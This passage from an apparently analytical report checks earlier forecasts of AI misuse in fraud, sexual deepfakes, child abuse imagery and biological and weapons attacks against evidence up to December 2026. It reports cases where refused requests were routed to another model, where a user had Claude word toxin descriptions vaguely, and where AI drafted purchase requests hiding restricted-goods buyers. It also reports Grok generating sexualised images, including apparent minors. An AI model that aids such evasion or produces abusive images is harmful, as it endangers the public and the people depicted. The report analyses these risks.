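| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (tricking companies into paying) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
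| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This method can miss cases that involved AI and include cases that didn't. A victim who never realised that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't know how far AI was involved. But a victim of a bogus scheme that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would probably mention AI even if the fraudster used none. Such schemes are common enough that they could account for a good part of the $632 million, but the report doesn't list them separately.

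The breakdown by crime type also omits roughly two in five of the AI-related complaints. It adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

Losses of all kinds rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all AI-related losses were new, which is very unlikely, they would explain only about a fifth of that increase. AI could have caused most of it only if victims missed AI's role in a large majority of cases, which is possible but unproven.

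The kinds of fraud that forecasters described most vividly account for small losses in these figures. "Distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may use a cloned voice, cost American victims a little over $5 million. AI-related business email compromise cost $30 million in the whole year, slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud. A single large case could therefore double that total, so it is a poor basis for judging trends.

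The number of complaints is more useful to the company worried about its accounts clerk. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, or about one in 180. Even if victims failed to notice AI in nine out of ten cases where it was used, it would have played a part in only about one case in 18. The company should still take precautions against cloned voices, but a rule about ringing back is worth having mainly because it also stops fraud that doesn't involve AI.

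Forecasts correctly predicted that criminals would use AI to impersonate people and that victims would lose money. The judgement that AI would make fraud more frequent can't be checked, because the FBI has only one year of figures. The judgement that AI would make fraud more sophisticated is easier to accept, since a fake meeting is more elaborate than a fake email, but a few elaborate cases don't show that fraud in general became more sophisticated.

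The record also confirms that AI is usually only one part of a fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), whose cases include romance scams, found that offenders typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

### The harm that forecasters mentioned in passing

In late 2017 users of the website Reddit began sharing pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of other people, mostly famous women. The word "deepfake" also originated on Reddit. Brundage and colleagues were then finishing their report and gave the subject one paragraph, at the end of the chapter on political security. They presented the videos as an early sign that people might stop trusting what they see, and as an example of how websites can slow the spread of a tool. They didn't discuss the harm to the women, and none of their 19 scenarios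 involves sexual images.

By 2019, three years before the Zelensky video, deepfakes were already used mainly to make pornography without consent. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online that year and classified 96% of them as nonconsensual pornography.

The forecasters' backgrounds may explain the gap. The Oxford workshop behind the 2018 report brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cyber security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. People in those fields study states, terrorists and professional criminals, and few of them study jealous former partners or cruel teenagers.

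The UK government's 2023 paper did better, at least for children. It named child sexual abuse images among the risks most likely to appear and to have the highest impact up to 2025, and judged it "highly likely" that criminals' use of AI would make such images more frequent and sophisticated. But its longer list of "the most significant risks" includes cyber attacks, political influence and weapons, but not abuse images or fraud. The paper doesn't mention sexual deepfakes of adults.

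### Counting fake sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, confirmed 51 reports of AI-generated material in 2023 and 245 in 2024. In 2025 its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. The charity put about two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

The UK government's judgement about these images was therefore right, whether "to 2025" means the start or the end of that year, and its Brier score is 0.02. The size of the increase is less certain, because the total depends partly on where the charity's analysts look, and one large collection can raise it considerably. But a rise from 13 videos to 3,440 is much too big to be explained only by more thorough searching. Software that could produce realistic video had become widely available in between.

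American figures are larger and easier to misread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, had about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had collected for training AI. These were a serious discovery, but they aren't evidence that offenders made a million new images with AI. A forecaster who relied on the total would have concluded that misuse rose fifteenfold in 2025, although most of the increase came from one company checking its own data.

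The Internet Watch Foundation's count has no equivalent for adults. The best indication of scale comes from the chatbot Grok at the start of 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's pictures and estimated that it had produced about three million sexualised ones in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and it couldn't establish how many of the people shown were real or had consented. Even if only one picture in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 pictures, about twice the number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace found in 2019.

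Surveys can find victims who never report anything. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, reported in 2025 that about one in 17 of the young people it surveyed said somebody had made a fake nude picture of them. The FBI received only 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children that year. Those complaints involved losses totaling less than $10,000, so a forecaster who ranked harms by the money victims lost would have put this one near the bottom.

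### Whether motive and ease predicted what came first

If threats depend on capability and intent, AI misuse should appear soonest where many people already want to do the harm and lack only a little of the skill it takes. The record broadly fits this prediction.

| Harm | Who already had the motive | What stood in the way after the fake was made | Early case | Scale by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
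| Sexual images of adults | Many ordinary people | Almost nothing | 2017 | Probably very large |
| Sexual images of children | Existing offenders | Almost nothing | By 2023 | Thousands of confirmed videos in a year |
| Impersonation fraud | Many criminals | Convincing the victim and moving the money | 2019 | Tens of millions of dollars a year in reported American losses, or more |
| Political deception | States and partisans | Reaching people and changing their minds | By 2022 | Many attempts, no proven effect on a result |

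This is a weak test, because there are only four cases and anyone choosing them in 2026 knows how they turned out. The dates also come only from early public cases.

Ease alone doesn't explain the order either. People made the first face-swapped videos even though it took patience and some technical knowledge, so the motive must have been strong. Simple apps came later and made the harm common. Political fakes don't fit the theory well. Many people wanted to deceive voters, and the Biden recording cost only $1 to make, yet the effect was too small for anyone to detect.

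The main difference between the four harms seems to be how much remains to be done after the AI has made the fake. A fake nude picture can humiliate someone as soon as a classmate sees it. A cloned voice is useless to a thief until a clerk believes it, a bank makes the transfer and the thief gets the money out. A fake speech has to reach people who don't already agree with it and change some of their minds. A forecaster in 2018 could have worked this out by listing the steps between the finished fake and the harm, without knowing how good the technology would become.

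## Checking past forecasts of biological, chemical and other physical attacks

By December 2026 there was no public record of anyone causing mass casualties with a biological or chemical weapon that AI had helped them make. That fits the British government's 2023 forecast, but such attacks were extremely rare before AI too, so a few years without one are very weak evidence that the forecast was sound. Forecasters did much worse at predicting what AI would be able to do. In one survey, most respondents expected AI to match leading virologists on a test after 2030, and it did so within months.

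### What forecasters expected

In October 2023 the UK government judged that, to 2025, dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (95–100%) remain an obstacle to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Attackers would still need materials and equipment, which a chatbot can't deliver. The government also expected other barriers to making weapons to persist, including the need for "tacit knowledge" (practical skill learned by doing), though it thought these barriers were getting lower.

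Brundage and colleagues listed five physical scenarios in 2018, all involving drones, robots or automated weapons. None of their 19 scenarios involves a biological or chemical weapon.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) is the largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with excellent forecasting records, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models*, the specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

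Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, which is harder than answering questions about it. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

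The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The AI models had their safety filters turned off, so refusals did not hold people back.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

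This doesn't prove that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of people without AI.

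The effect may have been small partly because YouTube was a good alternative. Both groups rated it as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph. The models also made frequent mistakes on the task that required the most planning, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The trial could overstate or understate the danger. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let people attempt the tasks separately, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI or some training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Most importantly, the trial used models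 from mid-2025, and much stronger ones were available by December 2026.

### How forecasters reacted

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the central tasks:

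| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but only 17 of them took part.

Participants in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, while participants in the second overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Someone who knew only about the first mistake might have concluded that experts generally worry too little about AI, and then made the second mistake.

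Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the group said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. These estimates include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so the risk from deliberate attacks alone should be lower.

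The specialists in the first survey said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had matched them by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. This may not be a contradiction, because the two groups and questions were slightly different. But it is a reason to ask forecasters again when a condition is met, instead of assuming they would stand by their earlier number.

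### What Anthropic concluded about later models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

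The verdicts also depend on where the company sets the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that by August the higher threshold covered only whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, and left out other ways the model might help. The 2025 trial can't settle this disagreement because it tested novices using weaker models.

An attacker's capability also depends on which version of a model they can get. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests because it had been stopping too much legitimate work. It still blocked requests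 about virology and toxicology.

### Biology that could be innocent

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

In one case, somebody asked for help with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, but the developers of the scientists' platform had arranged for another company's model to answer whatever Claude refused. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, which the investigators think gave mostly clerical help. In a third, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant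 application for a study of how a virus related to smallpox evades the immune system.

All of this research could lead to a better vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. The scientists hid their locations, which looks suspicious, but they had an ordinary reason to do so because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their countries. One asked Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. This is harder to explain innocently, though scientists also keep secrets from competitors.

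Asking the scientists might not reveal a programme's intent either, because an institution can have aims its staff don't know about. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

A forecaster should therefore not count these cases as five attempted attacks. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It called its cases evidence of states' interest in using its models for research with possible military applications, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

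The cases show a gap in the forecasts, which were mostly about novices. A state laboratory already has equipment, materials and skilled staff, so the obstacles that stop a novice hardly apply to it.

### Rockets and drones

Intent is much clearer in the report's six conventional weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

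A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets without anyone's approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards.

Anthropic says the people developing weapons already had the hardware and knew how to use it. AI saved them programming work but didn't supply the parts, which supports the British judgement about supply chains. A second Russian case supports it less well, because the user had Claude find foreign middlemen and draft purchase requests that hid the real buyers of restricted goods. Parts may therefore become easier to get even if AI never learns to make them, because it can do much of the paperwork involved in getting them past export controls.

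### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 an American special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the answers contained information already on the public internet, along with warnings. The soldier had years of military training and could have used a search engine, so AI probably made little difference.

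In May 2025 a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They charged a second man with sending him a large quantity of chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done.

The teenager who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala that month had also used AI, but he didn't need technical help to carry out a knife attack. None of these three cases caused harm that would not have occurred without AI. The best evidence that AI made a difference is still the unverified testimony of the former Boko Haram fighters.

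As more people use chatbots routinely, a forecast that "an attacker will use AI" will come true more often, even if AI adds nothing to the attacks.

### Verdicts

The table leaves out wars, as the British assessment did.

| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023: supply chains will almost certainly remain an obstacle, to 2025 | The Palm Springs bomber relied on a supplier, and there is no known sophisticated attack in which AI removed the problem | Happened (Brier score 0.0006) |
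| UK government, 2023: other barriers, such as practical skill, will persist | Only nine of 153 novices completed the central laboratory tasks in 2025 | Happened (no probability given) |
| UK government, 2023: physical risks will likely rise as AI enters more physical systems | Nobody has measured this risk | Cannot be judged |
| UK government, 2023: AI has "the potential" to improve terrorists' weapons and planning | No outcome could contradict this | Cannot be judged |
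| 2018 scenario: terrorists misuse commercial AI systems, such as self-driving vehicles | The Palm Springs bomber used a chatbot; it is rarely clear how far a terrorist's drone steered itself | Happened if a chatbot counts, otherwise cannot be judged |
| 2018 scenario: AI gives unskilled attackers expert abilities | Nobody has shown that a particular attacker would have failed without AI | Cannot be judged |
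| 2018 scenario: one person attacks with many self-flying drones | No known case | Did not happen |
| 2018 scenario: swarms of robots watch large areas and attack together | The Russian freelancers got as far as simulation | Did not happen |
| 2018 scenario: machines attack while out of contact with the attacker | A wrecked drone may not reveal whether anyone was steering it | Cannot be judged |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025: AI will match top virologists on a test after 2030 (most participants) | o3 did so by April 2025 | Happened at least five years early |

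If attacks in war count, the scenario about machines out of contact with their operators came true, because Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can steer themselves for the last part of their flight.

The British government's near-perfect score on supply chains is little evidence of its forecasting skill, because almost anything that makes an attack harder counts as an "impediment". The judgement would have been wrong only if materials and equipment had stopped mattering altogether.

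### What four quiet years show

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by December 2026 there had been about four years without a known mass-casualty biological or chemical attack that used AI. If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* years without an attack, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* a year. For four years the limit is 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years, which is far higher than almost anybody had predicted. Lower rates fit the record easily:

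| True rate | Chance of four quiet years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 2% |
| One every ten years | 67% |
| 1.5% a year | 94% |
| 0.3% a year | 99% |

The last two rates are the specialists' forecasts for a human-caused epidemic with and without AI that matches top virologists. Four years without such an epidemic are almost equally likely under either rate, so they give little reason to prefer one. Ruling out a rate of 1.5% would take 200 years without one.

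The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is a poor assumption when AI keeps improving. Anthropic first warned in June 2026 that one of its models could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. If an analyst counts only the six months since then, the limit is six attacks a year. No terrorist has caused a deadly epidemic in the past 50 years, which gives a limit of 0.06 a year, but nearly all of those years were before chatbots.

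Some attacks might also go unrecognised. Anthropic points out that if somebody released a virus that already circulates naturally, the outbreak would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. And when there are few or no recorded attacks, we can't tell from the record whether people lacked the ability or the desire to attack, or whether the police stopped them.

### Preparing for an unlikely attack

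*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies the argument about whether to prepare. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

| | Without further help from AI | If AI gives strong help with the science and the planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
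| Plausible range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

These probabilities are low because few people intend to carry out such an attack. Righetti estimates that even among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, only about three in ten million would try one in a given year. People who want to kill usually choose a gun, a vehicle or a bomb, which are simpler and easier to aim. An epidemic would also kill the attacker's own supporters.

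Intent is not enough either, even when a group is well funded. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped.

Sceptics can also argue that earlier warnings were exaggerated. Experts surveyed in 2005 estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, and the Graham-Talent commission issued its warning in 2008. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI's effect on biological risk were often speculative or used immature methods.

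Those who argue for preparing accept that an attack is unlikely in any one year, but they point to how many people an epidemic could kill and how quickly AI is changing. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an engineered virus spreads. The research organisation GovAI warns in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents can already do some biological design work by themselves and may one day automate laboratory work too. That would remove the need for the practical skill that most novices in the trial lacked.

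Waiting for an attack before acting would be a mistake, because defences take time to build. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, specialists put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. But *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the five biology cases, points to gaps in both DNA screening and American rules for risky research.

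The argument for preparing is stronger for epidemics than for other physical attacks, since a bomb or a poison can't spread from person to person. By Righetti's figures, a measure that halved the higher risk would save an average of 7,000 lives a year, although in almost every year it would appear to have saved nobody. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his model gave somewhat lower estimates, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti also worked on both the 2025 survey and the laboratory trial, so these sources are less independent of each other than they look.

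The weakest number in the model is the share of capable people who would attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that this share would double among people without doctorates if AI gave them strong help, because an easier attack might tempt more of them. Nobody has a good way to check that assumption. If the true share were ten times lower, the expected deaths would be about ten times lower.
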